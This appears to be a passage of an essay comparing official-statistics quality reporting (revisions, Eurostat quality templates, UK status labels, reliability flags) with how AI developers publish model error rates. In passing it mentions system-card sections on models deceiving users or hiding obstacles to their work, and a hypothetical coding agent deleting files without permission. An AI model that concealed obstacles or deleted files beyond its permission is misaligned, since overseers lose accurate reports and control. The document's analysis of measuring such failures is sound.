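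The unemployment rate never goes through a benchmark revision because there is no fuller source to check it against, but Decker warns against counting this in its favour. A figure that nobody can check will look more stable than one that is checked every year. Producers can also be punished for revising openly, as when President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS in August 2025 after a report with large downward revisions. A system card that has not changed since its release may be accurate, or the developer may not have checked it for errors.

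The payroll survey is checked against tax records, but none of the changes to AI scores described above brought in evidence from a fuller source. Anthropic scored the same BrowseComp answers more carefully, and METR used more tasks of a similar kind and a better curve. These changes make the test results more accurate, but they don't show whether the tests predicted how the models would behave for users.

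The most obvious fuller source is the model's behaviour in actual use, but it has its own problems. When METR repeated a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested and that the method was no longer reliable. This is non-response error, and it grew worse as the tools became more useful.

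Records of conversations avoid that problem, because the developer has them whether or not users volunteer. But someone still has to decide which answers were wrong. For common failures, judging a sample is enough. To measure a rate of 5 failures per 1,000 conversations to within 1 per 1,000, a developer would need to judge about 19,000 randomly chosen conversations. Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, and a judge model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, there would be about a thousand false alarms for each real case, so people would have to read everything the judge flagged.

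### Comparing predictions with use

A developer could still test its own predictions. Before release, it would publish an expected failure rate for ordinary use and define failure exactly. After release, it would measure the rate in a random sample of conversations, using the same definition, judge and model version. If it changed the judge, nobody could tell whether a difference between the two rates came from the model or the judging. Anthropic has already used some evidence of this kind in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which drew on trial use by its own staff and by outside customers who had agreed to have their use analysed. Such trials can reveal behaviour that tests miss, but customers who volunteer may not resemble the rest, and an exploratory analysis does not check a predicted rate.

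One comparison would reveal little, but a series would give readers something like the BLS's revision history. Suppose a developer's record looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| Release | Predicted failures per 1,000 conversations | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

Every revision is upward, by an average of 2.5 failures per 1,000, so the developer's tests underestimate failures. The measured failure rate is about 1.7 times the predicted rate. If the developer predicted 3 failures per 1,000 for its next model, readers could reasonably expect about 5.

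An obvious objection is that the model will be obsolete by the time anyone knows its true failure rate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by June the newest Opus model was version 4.8. A revision that took eleven months, like the BLS's, would arrive when few readers still cared about the failure rate, whereas historians and economists will use the March 2025 job count for decades.

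Part of this objection concerns speed, and developers can be much faster than the BLS. They don't have to wait for employers to file tax returns, so they could publish a rate from the first month of use within a few weeks. Models also don't disappear as soon as a successor arrives. When Fable 5 was released, requests that triggered its safeguards in Anthropic's own apps went to Opus 4.8, so users of the newest model were sometimes relying on an older one.

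A series of comparisons measures the developer's testing more than any one model. Release A's record can therefore still help readers interpret the prediction for release E, even if release A is no longer in use, provided that the tests go wrong in a similar way each time. That is far from certain, because newer models are better at recognising tests, users find new tasks for them, and developers rewrite the tests. The BLS's errors are unsteady even though its survey changes slowly. Its revision for March 2025 removed 862,000 jobs from the count, while the preliminary revision for March 2026 would remove 79,000. Readers would do better to use a developer's record to widen the range around a new prediction than to multiply the prediction by 1.7 and trust the result.

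## Quality dimensions and standard quality reports

Small revisions show that an office's early figures are close to its later ones. The figures can still be of little use if they come out too late for users' decisions, or if a change of definition makes this year's figures impossible to compare with last year's. European statistical offices therefore judge their figures on several dimensions and report on each under fixed headings.

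### The five output dimensions

Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, forms the European Statistical System together with the national statistical offices. Eurostat's *European quality standards* divides quality into that of the institution, its processes and its outputs. The system's code of practice has five principles for outputs, the figures themselves. Most of the definitions below come from the EU's regulation on statistics, which Eurostat's *European Statistical System handbook for quality and metadata reports 2020 edition* (2020) reproduces.

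Relevance is the degree to which statistics meet their users' needs. An accurate national unemployment rate has little relevance for a mayor who needs the rate for one town.

Accuracy is the closeness of an estimate to the unknown true value. The code pairs it with reliability, the closeness of early estimates to later ones. The US unemployment rate is reliable in this sense, but nobody can check its accuracy.

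Timeliness is the time between an event and the publication of figures about it. Punctuality is the delay between the announced publication date and the actual one. The jobs report of 4 December 2026 described the pay period that included 12 November, a lag of about three weeks. Census results published on the announced date, three years after people filled in the forms, are punctual but not timely.

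Comparability concerns how different definitions and methods affect comparisons between places, industries or periods. Coherence is how reliably users can combine figures from different sources. For example, users cannot combine the American payroll and household surveys to calculate the number of jobs per worker.

Accessibility and clarity are the conditions under which users can obtain, use and interpret the data. A free table without definitions is accessible but not clear.

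### Early figures and accurate figures

Improving a figure on one dimension often makes it worse on another. The ONS's early GDP estimates come about two years before the detailed ones. Suppose an early estimate of annual growth is typically wrong by 0.5 percentage points and a detailed one by 0.1. Without the early estimate, users might assume growth was the same as the year before. If that guess is typically wrong by 1.5 points, the early estimate removes two-thirds of their error. The detailed estimate is more accurate but comes too late for a central bank that had to set interest rates two years earlier. In a steady economy, the guess might be wrong by only 0.4 points, and users would then do better to ignore the early estimate.

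Offices deal with this conflict by publishing both figures, which is why they need revisions. Relevance and comparability are harder to reconcile. When new kinds of work appear, an old definition of employment becomes less relevant, but a new definition breaks the series. Recalculating the older figures using the new definition solves this only if the office has kept enough detailed data.

AI developers mostly publish only the early figure. A system card comes out with the model, before many people have used it, and the next model soon follows. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and its card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). These intervals of twelve and ten weeks are little longer than the BLS takes to reach its third estimate for a single month.

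### The European quality report

European statistical offices write their quality reports to a template, the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS). Eurostat published it in 2013, merging two older templates so that an office could write each description once and use it in both user and producer reports. User reports should let people judge whether the figures suit their purpose, and producer reports should help staff find problems to fix.

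SIMS has 19 main headings and 80 sub-headings, which cover definitions, the population, the reference period, the release policy, confidentiality, cost and each of the quality dimensions. The producer and user reports share 48 of the sub-headings, while 24 appear only in the producer report and 8 only in the user report.

Most headings take text. There are also 16 standard indicators, which an office has to calculate by set formulas. All of them belong in the producer report and eight in the user report. These are some of the 16:

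| Indicator | What the office calculates |
|---|---|
| Unit non-response rate | Share of selected people or firms that gave no usable reply |
| Data revision, average size | Average gap between early and later versions of a figure |
| Punctuality | Days between the announced date and the actual one |
| Length of comparable time series | Number of periods since the last break in the series |
| Asymmetry for mirror flows | Gap between two countries' figures for the same flow |
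| Metadata completeness rate | Share of the required descriptions that the office supplied |

Statisticians can check trade figures without a more accurate source by comparing mirror flows, which are two countries' records of the same trade. If France reports €10 billion of exports to Germany and Germany reports €11 billion of imports from France, the gap is about 10 per cent of the average of the two figures. At least one figure is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

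National quality reports follow a common template but still vary in quality, as the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found when it examined European statistics in 2022. Eurostat's handbook shows similar variation, using real reports as examples and pointing out the weaknesses of the poorer ones.

Britain regulates what quality reporting must achieve more than the form it takes. Standard 7 in the autumn 2025 edition of the UK Statistics Authority's code of practice requires producers to explain the quality of their statistics prominently, including strengths, limitations and uncertainty. Under its six practices, producers must explain why they chose their data sources, anticipate how people might misunderstand them, and give error estimates where possible. They must also summarise how uncertainty may affect use in words, numbers or graphics, give notice of planned changes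 in method, and flag statistics that are still under development. Standard 7 has no set list of indicators, so British producers have more freedom than they would under SIMS to put the most important weakness first, but also to leave something out.

### The offices' own framework for algorithms

Statistical offices increasingly use machine learning, for example to sort written job titles into standard occupations. An international group of offices developed the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms for such uses. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) lists the framework's five dimensions as accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness. Explainability is how well people can understand why an algorithm produced a result. Reproducibility is whether repeating the work gives the same result. Cost effectiveness is accuracy relative to cost.

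Tam's own work shows why reproducibility needs a careful definition. Tam had an AI assistant write code for a new sampling method and tested the method on 50 random samples from Australian census data. The method's 95 per cent intervals should have contained the true employment figure for New South Wales in about 95 per cent of samples, but did so in only 70 per cent. After Tam changed the model, the share rose to 98 per cent on the same samples. On 50 new samples, with the code rewritten in another programming language, it was 86 per cent. Anyone who reran the code for the changed model on the original samples would have reproduced the 98 per cent, which was probably too high. Tam considers 86 per cent compatible with the 95 per cent target, although Tam's range for it, 73 to 94 per cent, ends just below the target.

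The framework omits relevance, punctuality, coherence, comparability, accessibility and clarity. This makes sense for statistical offices, because an algorithm that sorts job titles produces an intermediate result, and the office's ordinary quality report on the final employment figures covers the rest. A company that sells a language model has no such report, so if it adopted only the framework's five dimensions, it would leave out much of what users need.

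Other statisticians have kept more of the European list of quality dimensions. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) describes earlier work that applied relevance, coherence and clarity to machine learning. It also describes a proposal by Saidani and colleagues to add robustness, which means that a model should remain accurate when the population changes. Robustness matters more for commercial models than for a statistical office's classifier of job titles, because the users and uses of commercial models change faster than the wording of job titles.

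### Templates for AI models

AI researchers have had templates since at least 2019, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, proposed a short document with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and caveats. The paper recommended reporting results separately by characteristics such as age or skin type, with confidence intervals where possible. System cards grew out of this idea and are much longer, but they no longer share common headings.

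Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards trace each AI benchmark score to its source. Software collects public information and organises it into 28 fields, so the cards do not rely on developers to fill in a form. It then flags missing test settings, thin documentation, who reported the score, and disagreement between reporters. The check for disagreement is much like comparing mirror flows, but its 5 per cent threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements it finds may be due to chance.

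Like SIMS, Evaluation Cards use one record to serve two audiences. Researchers see which settings are missing, while other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards have no grades or pass marks.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 makes some disclosure compulsory for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have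 their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither article names a metric or requires a margin of error. An employer might receive a CV-screening tool with a declared accuracy of 90 per cent, which could mean agreement with recruiters, agreement with past hiring decisions or a score on the provider's own test set. The Act requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods, which would have to specify how accuracy is calculated, as formulas do for indicators in SIMS.

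General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025. A voluntary EU code of practice includes a model documentation form that covers details such as architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use. Signatories must keep old versions of the form for ten years, as a statistical office keeps its vintages. Authorities can request the form, and companies that build on the model receive part of it. The form has no entry for an error rate, but for the most capable models, a separate safety report to the EU's AI Office covers test results.

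| Template | Who fills it in | Main readers | What it holds about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMS user report | Statistical office | Anyone | Eight standard indicators and text |
| Model card (2019) | Developer, voluntarily | Anyone | Results by group, with intervals where possible |
| Evaluation Cards | Software, from public records | Anyone | Published scores, with flags for missing details |
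| AI Act instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system | Organisations that deploy it | Accuracy, by a metric the Act does not name |
| EU model documentation form | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities and firms that build on the model | No error rate |

### A quality report for GPT-6 Astra

A European statistical office writes a quality report about one set of statistics, so a fair test of the format should cover one figure rather than a whole system card. The table fills in some of the main SIMS fields for the 4.2 per cent hallucination rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, using what OpenAI has published about it.

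| SIMS field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contact | OpenAI |
| Definition | Unclear; apparently misleading claims by the model about its own abilities |
| Population | Empty |
| Unit of measure | Per cent, of an unclear total |
| Sampling error | Empty; outsiders lack the number of test items |
| Data revision, average size | Empty; there is no second, fuller estimate |
| Time lag | None; OpenAI published the figure with the model |
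| Punctuality | Not applicable without an announced date |
| Length of comparable series | Two models (12.2, then 4.2 per cent) |
| Coherence with other sources | Artificial Analysis reports 51 per cent under the same name, for a different measure |
| Accessibility | Free online |

The figure does well on timeliness and accessibility. The fields a reader would need to interpret it are mostly empty or unclear.

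How much the missing number of test items matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If OpenAI tested each model on its own random set of prompts, the fall from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent would exceed its 95 per cent margin of error with about 90 prompts per model. Most tests are bigger than that, so the improvement is probably real, though it may not be clear what improved. The 4.2 per cent figure itself is less certain. Its margin of error would be about 1.8 points either way with 500 prompts and about 0.6 with 5,000.

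The system card describes its other measure of hallucination, which OpenAI based on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, much more fully. That description would fill in a quality report's entries for the definition, the population and the unit, and part of the entry on coverage error.

The comparable series may also be short because system cards do not keep the same headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks after Astra's, has a section on "blocker deception", a model's failure to mention obstacles to its work. Astra's card has sections on deceiving users, but none with that name. European statistical offices share the SIMS headings, so an office that renamed one would no longer match the others.

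### Why the fields are empty

A developer may leave a field empty because it has no data, because nobody has a workable definition, or because it prefers not to publish. OpenAI must know how many items its test has, what counts as a failure and where the prompts came from, so most of the gaps for the 4.2 per cent figure come from not publishing. Publishing the number of items would not help anyone cheat on the test. Since OpenAI described the flagged conversations adequately in the same document, the gap looks more like neglect than deliberate secrecy, but outsiders cannot be sure.

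Wider evidence suggests the problem is common. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and AI benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and the developers' contained none. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was missing from 94 per cent of all the results they examined. Whoever ran the test chose that setting or accepted a default, so the information exists or once did. Some of it may be in footnotes missed by the software that collected the records. The absence of settings from the developers' records may therefore partly reflect how they publish, but their results are still harder to check.

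Commercial secrecy explains other gaps. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The EU's documentation form covers several of these items. Competitors could use these details, and researchers could use them to look for contamination, but a customer who wants to know how often the model is wrong does not need to know its architecture. The number of test items would help that customer much more, and disclosing it would give competitors almost nothing useful.

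The revision field is empty because data are missing. A fuller estimate would need the judged sample of real conversations described in the previous section. Developers have some of the data this requires. For example, Astra's card includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on OpenAI's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

The lack of a definition is the hardest gap to fill, and it appears when someone wants a rate for everyday use. Puts and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory packs bolts in boxes of 100. Its owner may want to know how many bolts in a particular box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. The number in the box is fixed, and a large enough sample will show it. The machine's average also covers bolts it has not made yet, so estimating it requires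 assuming that the machine will keep working the same way.

Official statistics mostly describe populations that already exist. A sample of one week's conversations with an AI model would too, so a developer could fill in the population field of a quality report for it. Buyers want to know how the model will perform in future use, which is harder to predict than the output of a bolt machine. The machine receives much the same steel every day, while a language model's failure rate depends on what users type. No definition of the population would produce a single failure rate for every future use, so an honest report on future performance would leave the field empty and explain why.

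### Whether templates produce information

Templates have a poor reputation among people who have to fill them in. A producer can complete every heading with sentences that are true of any product, and a regulator can accept the report because every heading is filled in. An office could score 100 per cent this way on the metadata completeness rate, an indicator in SIMS. Evaluation Cards have a similar score, which Reuel and colleagues acknowledge does not measure rigour. Language models have made the problem worse, because they can write a plausible paragraph under any heading in seconds.

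The uneven reports in Europe support part of this objection. National offices had the same headings, a handbook and a legal duty to report, and their reports still differed in quality. But some offices did use the headings to say something useful, and the auditors could see the difference because the headings were the same.

Reuel and colleagues found that the median AI benchmark had documentation for only 10.7 per cent of their schema, or about 3 of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the descriptive fields, so the median benchmark had none, and the low figure partly reflects the database's limited coverage. Even so, it suggests that missing information is a more pressing problem in AI than empty prose. Reuel and colleagues also report that documentation that developers have to write by hand has not been widely adopted.

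A report field that requires a number is harder to fill with an empty statement than one that accepts text. "Non-response was monitored throughout" could appear in any report, whereas a non-response rate of 45 per cent describes a particular survey. The number still needs a fixed formula, just as a hallucination rate needs a stated denominator.

A useful template for an AI error rate could therefore be very short. It would list the numerator and denominator, the number of test items, where the items came from, how the scorer treated refusals, and the previous model's result on the same items. The tester already has these facts, and none requires a general definition of hallucination. A developer could add the longer accounts of method that Standard 7 calls for, but readers would find these facts in the same place in every card.

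The template should also require a reason for every blank. Three codes would be enough: "not measured", "not defined" and "not disclosed". Statistical tables already use different symbols for a true zero and a missing value, because a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion. In the report on GPT-6 Astra, the number of test items would be "not disclosed" and the average revision "not measured". A developer would probably be reluctant to print "not disclosed" beside something as harmless as the number of test items, and might supply the number instead. But it could also falsely write "not measured" to hide a result it disliked, and nobody outside the company could tell.

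## Status labels, reliability flags and advice on use

Even a complete quality report leaves readers to work out what they can safely conclude from a figure. Ed Humpherson, who heads the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), treats this as a separate problem in *Uncertainty in official statistics* (2024). He distinguishes *specific uncertainty*, how far an estimate may be from the truth, from *contextual uncertainty*, how much weight a user can put on the estimate when making a decision.

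A margin of error around one month's British unemployment rate describes the uncertainty in that figure. A minister who wants to know whether unemployment has fallen since last month also needs to know that the survey interviews entirely different households in consecutive months. The ONS therefore advises users to compare April with January, which shares about 80 per cent of its households, rather than with March.

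### Stock phrases and chatbot notices

In 2022 OSR reviewed how British public bodies present uncertainty in their statistics. Some presented estimates as exact figures. Others told readers to treat the figures "with caution" and gave no further help. Humpherson considers both approaches inadequate. Stock warnings are easy to ignore, and they are so vague that some readers misuse the figure while others wrongly decide that they cannot use it at all.

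Data tables were a particular weakness. Many gave no sign that their numbers were estimates, even when the accompanying release explained this well, and people who download a table often never open the release. The Department for Education printed confidence intervals in its tables of primary school results but did not explain how to read them.

The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018) includes a good example of advice on use. It reproduces part of a release on road casualties, with one heading for what readers can conclude and another for what they cannot. Readers could conclude that total casualties had fallen, but not that the roads had become less deadly, because the fall in deaths was small enough to be chance. They also could not safely compare serious injuries with the year before, because about half of police forces had changed how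 they recorded severity.

The notices on AI chatbots closely resemble the phrases OSR rejected. In early 2023, the line under ChatGPT's text box warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". OpenAI later replaced it with a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Unlike "with caution", the newer wording gives people something to do, but it no longer hints at where mistakes are likely.

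The warning under a chatbot's text box is understandably general, because it has to cover every question anyone might ask, whereas a statistician writes a warning for one table. But the software could show a more specific warning once it has the question and the answer. A developer that had measured how often its model invents court cases could display that rate whenever an answer cites a case the model has not looked up. This would require error rates for different kinds of answer, which developers mostly do not publish. Users might also ignore such notices as readily as the current one if they appeared under every second answer.

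### The Labour Force Survey's labels

A status label applies to a whole set of statistics. The UK has three:

- *Accredited official statistics*: OSR has assessed the statistics and judged that they comply with the code of practice.
- *Official statistics*: the producer has to follow the code, but the statistics have no accreditation.
- *Official statistics in development*: the producer is still testing new or changed statistics with users.

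Under the Government Analysis Function's *Publishing official statistics in development* (2019), a producer using the third label should explain what is new, ask for feedback and state when it expects to remove the label. One criterion for using the label is a defined, time-limited programme of work. Under OSR's *Deciding when to stop using the label*, the producer can either publish the figures as ordinary official statistics, stop producing them, or continue the development and be clear about what further testing it needs. The producer should not use the label indefinitely or as a sign of poor quality.

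The UK Labour Force Survey shows how hard these rules are to follow. It asks households about work, much as the American household survey does. Its response rate fell from 47.6 per cent in the summer of 2013 to as low as 14.6 per cent a decade later, according to *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026). In October 2023 an ONS official wrote in an email that the sample for one industry had "collapsed to only five individuals", as quoted in *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals' ONS internal emails reveal* (Uhlig). That month the ONS suspended publication of the survey's figures. It resumed in February 2024, when the survey's labour market statistics lost their accredited status. The ONS then labelled the figures as in development "until further review".

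This label came close to the use that OSR rules out, because it had no end date and the ONS gave poor response as the reason for it. The ONS did have a programme of improvements, in which it enlarged the sample, hired interviewers, returned to face-to-face interviews and paid respondents more, but the label still lasted about two and a half years.

McKeown and Woolford (2026) told the regulator in August 2026, in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, that the ONS would drop the label and publish the figures as ordinary official statistics because the number of responses had recovered. The ONS would not ask for accreditation again, since it wanted to concentrate on a replacement survey. It has delayed the switch to that survey from November 2026 to 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford* (2026).

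OSR responded by changing the accreditation status of 20 sets of statistics from "suspended" to "cancelled". These statistics rely on the survey or its offshoot, the Annual Population Survey, and include figures on smoking and the Welsh language. The regulator explained in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* that the decision did not reflect concerns about quality, but anyone who saw only the word "cancelled" would probably assume that it did.

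The new label is not very informative either. In early 2026 the survey's dataset covered 80,078 people, about 95 per cent of the number in late 2019. But part of that recovery came from approaching more households, and the response rate in Great Britain was only 25.1 per cent, according to the ONS. People who drop out between interviews are disproportionately unemployed or in their twenties, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

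The ONS has begun to estimate the effect by linking the survey to payroll tax records and adjusting the results to match (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026, *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*). The adjustment raised the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points and lowered it for the peak of the pandemic. It made little difference throughout 2025, which suggests that the survey has improved. The ONS calls this early research and has not changed its published figures.

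The ONS has given users the more specific advice to rely on payroll records when judging changes in employment. Improvements to the survey have changed its estimates, so a rise in measured employment might only mean that the survey had reached more people with jobs. *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (Curtis, 2026) points out that in November 2026 official unemployment had fallen to 4.6 per cent, but the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits had risen and payrolls had shrunk by 32,000. A reader who followed the ONS's advice would have concluded that employment had fallen. But payroll records cover only employees, so they could not show whether unemployment had fallen.

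A label can also cover statistics that don't qualify for it. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) for October carried a single accredited official statistics badge at the top. The release combined data from payroll records and other sources with employment and unemployment rates from the Labour Force Survey, whose accreditation OSR had already cancelled.

### Preview labels on AI models

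AI developers often label new models as "previews". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, partly to learn from users' feedback. The ONS similarly publishes unfinished statistics to consult users, and also to get them used to new methods and give them useful information early.

Some AI previews have ended in the ways OSR describes for statistics. OpenAI released the model o1-preview in September 2024 and replaced it with the finished o1 that December. It released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers in July.

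The main difference is that a British producer of official statistics has to explain its testing to users beforehand, while "preview" in the software industry usually means only that a product may change or disappear at short notice. OpenAI warned at GPT-4.5's release that it might stop offering the model to software developers because it was expensive to run. That helped customers plan, but it did not tell them which abilities OpenAI was still testing or what result would end the preview.

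A developer could meet the British conditions in a short announcement. For example, it could say that a coding agent will stay in preview until 31 March while the company measures how often the agent deletes files without permission. If the rate in a random sample of sessions is below 1 in 1,000, the company will remove the preview label. Otherwise it will withdraw the agent, or extend the preview and explain why. The British rules do not require a numerical threshold, but one would help because a developer has a commercial interest in the label. It could remove the label early to attract cautious customers, or keep it for years to excuse failures. A statistical office also decides for itself when development has ended, but it has no product to sell.

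The British label describes a figure, while "preview" describes a product, so a closer equivalent would be a label on a test result. METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours came close. The publisher of a new AI benchmark could mark its scores "in development" until several judge models had scored the same answers and an outside group had repeated the test. Small changes would not need the label. OSR's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* makes the same exception, reserving the label for changes that affect how people should use the figures.

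### Reliability flags and missing cells

Status labels are too broad to show that a national figure is sound but the figure for one town is not. So statistical offices flag individual cells in a table and leave out the least reliable ones.

The ONS does so in its tables on earnings, which come from a 1 per cent sample of jobs in payroll tax records. It colours each estimate according to its *coefficient of variation*:

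coefficient of variation = standard error / estimate

If median pay for a group is £12,000, a standard error of £600 gives a coefficient of variation of 5 per cent, and a standard error of £3,000 gives 25 per cent. The ONS does not publish estimates with a coefficient above 20 per cent, or any that might reveal information about an individual. OSR praised the colours used to show reliability as simple and effective, but noted that any cut-off is crude because users differ in how accurate they need a figure to be.

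The same rule could apply to an AI model's error rates in different languages. These can vary widely. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 85.5 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in MMLU correctly in English and 62.0 per cent in Telugu, a language of southern India. An average over all languages would have hidden the gap. For an error rate, the coefficient of variation is approximately:

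√( (1 − error rate) / number of errors observed )

Suppose a developer's tests gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Language | Prompts | Errors | Error rate | Coefficient of variation | Under the 20% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 5% | Publish |
| Bengali | 300 | 45 | 15% | 14% | Publish |
| Welsh | 200 | 16 | 8% | 24% | Leave out |
| Yoruba | 30 | 12 | 40% | 22% | Leave out |

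The rule works badly here because leaving out the Yoruba figure would hide the most important warning in the table. The figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 22 to 58 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is nearly three times the English rate.

A developer could avoid the rule by reporting accuracy instead of errors. In the Welsh row, the figure would then be 92 per cent with the same standard error of 1.9 points. The coefficient of variation would be about 2 per cent, and the rule would allow publication.

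The formula also implies that an error rate needs about 25 observed errors to pass, however good the model is. A model that fails 8 per cent of the time produces that many in about 300 prompts, while one that fails 1 per cent of the time needs about 2,500. The rule therefore makes it harder to publish results for the better model. This problem matters less for earnings statistics, because median pay is never close to zero.

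AI testers would do better to publish every cell with its number of prompts and its interval, and to flag those with a margin wider than, say, 5 points. They can also collect more data where a cell has too little, which statistical offices usually cannot do. The ONS could not publish some figures, such as unemployment by age band within regions, because it had too few respondents. A developer with only 30 prompts in Yoruba can commission 300 more. This means paying translators and people to judge the answers, so an empty cell for a widely spoken language would mostly reflect how much the developer chose to spend.

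Results for groups of users are harder to obtain because developers often do not know a user's age or ethnicity. They can also be harder to publish, because a table cell based on a few people's conversations could reveal who those people are, just as one based on a few people's pay could. A developer might have to leave out such a cell even if the estimate was precise.

A flag based on sampling error can also give false reassurance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the coefficient of variation for GPT-4's Telugu score was below 1 per cent, and the ONS's rule would have passed it easily. But OpenAI had translated the questions by machine, and poor translations may have caused some of the gap between the Telugu and English scores. Adding more questions would not reveal this.

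### Lists of suitable and unsuitable uses

The regulator's favourite example in its 2022 review was a list in plain words. The Welsh Index of Multiple Deprivation ranks 1,909 small areas from the most to the least deprived, using 47 indicators of income, health, housing and other matters. Local authorities and charities use it to decide where to provide services. A one-page guide lists what the index can be used for, such as finding the most deprived areas or comparing how many of them different towns contain. It also lists five unsuitable uses:

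| Unsuitable use | Reason |
|---|---|
| Measuring how much more deprived one area is than another | Ranks give only the order |
| Using ranks to measure absolute change over time | An area's rank also depends on what happens in the others |
| Identifying deprived people | Some deprived people live in areas that are not deprived |
| Comparing Wales with other parts of the UK | Each country measures deprivation slightly differently |
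| Finding affluent areas | Lack of deprivation is not the same as affluence |

Every entry follows from how the statisticians built the index. They needed to know its construction and the mistakes people were likely to make with it, but they did not need to predict every use.

An employer could write a similar list for a tool that screens CVs. In the earlier example, recruiters disagreed with such a tool on 10 per cent of a random sample from an employer's 20,000 applications. The employer could advise staff to use the tool to rank applications for similar jobs, so that recruiters read the most promising first. It could warn them not to reject applicants on the tool's verdict alone, because a 10 per cent disagreement rate implies about 2,000 disputed verdicts a year. It could also warn against using the tool for kinds of job the employer did not advertise in 2026, since the sample contained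 no applications for them.

A general-purpose model has no such boundaries, and there is a strong case that a list of unsuitable uses would do harm. Users constantly find tasks that nobody tested, so any list short enough to read would omit most of the unsuitable ones, and people might take an omission for approval. A broad entry such as "Do not use for medicine" would deter someone who wants a leaflet explained as well as someone who wants a dose calculated. Warnings would also go out of date quickly, because a new model may do well what its predecessor did badly a few months earlier.

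But people can put the Welsh index to an unlimited number of uses too, and its five warnings are useful without being complete. Developers already name sensitive uses of their general-purpose models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored legal or medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional, and automating important decisions without human review in areas such as employment, housing and credit. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets similar conditions for consumer products in law, health care, insurance and finance, including review by a qualified professional.

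Unlike the Welsh list, these policies set out what customers may do, for reasons that include the law and the harm a mistake could cause. An employer should have a person review hiring decisions even if the model is very accurate. Readers therefore cannot infer from the policies what a model is bad at. The message on health is especially hard to interpret, because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model yet for health questions. General information differs from tailored advice, but a patient describing symptoms to a chatbot may not know which one they are getting.

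The Welsh approach transfers more easily if the list describes a published score instead of the whole model. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate, a measure of guessing, could come with this list:

| Suitable uses | Unsuitable uses |
|---|---|
| Comparing how readily models guess, on the same version of the test | Estimating how many everyday answers are false |
| Choosing a model for a system that can look up whatever the model declines to answer | Ranking models by how often the answers they give are right |
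| | Comparing the rate with a developer's own "hallucination rate" |

Artificial Analysis could write this list today, since every entry follows from the formula and the questions. A developer also knows which important uses it has not tested, and could list those too. That would address the worry about omissions better than a list of forbidden uses, because readers would not have to guess whether an unmentioned use was approved.

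This advice also helps outsiders to object when somebody misuses a figure. Mark Pont, who led the regulator's 2022 review, argues that no advice will stop deliberate misuse, but a prominent statement of what statistics do and do not show makes misuse easier to challenge. The UK Statistics Authority's code requires producers to monitor how people use their figures and to challenge notable misuse. A developer has less reason to challenge misuse that makes its product look better. Pont also points out that journalists can copy the advice into their reports. The Next Web could have done so in its report on GPT-6 Astra's "hallucination rate".

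## How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Many producers worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust, which could make them unwilling to publish advice on use. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for British analysts, warns that decision makers may lose confidence in an analysis if they learn how uncertain it is. The US National Academies reported that people may blame uncertainty on poor science. Osman and colleagues have argued that the drive for openness about uncertainty "does more harm than good". Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) collected warnings like these in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found little research behind them, and ran five experiments with 5,780 people.

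Producers may fear two different reactions to stated uncertainty. Readers may trust the number less, which is often sensible because an uncertain figure deserves less weight. They may also trust the producer less, which would penalize openness.

### Ranges and verbal warnings

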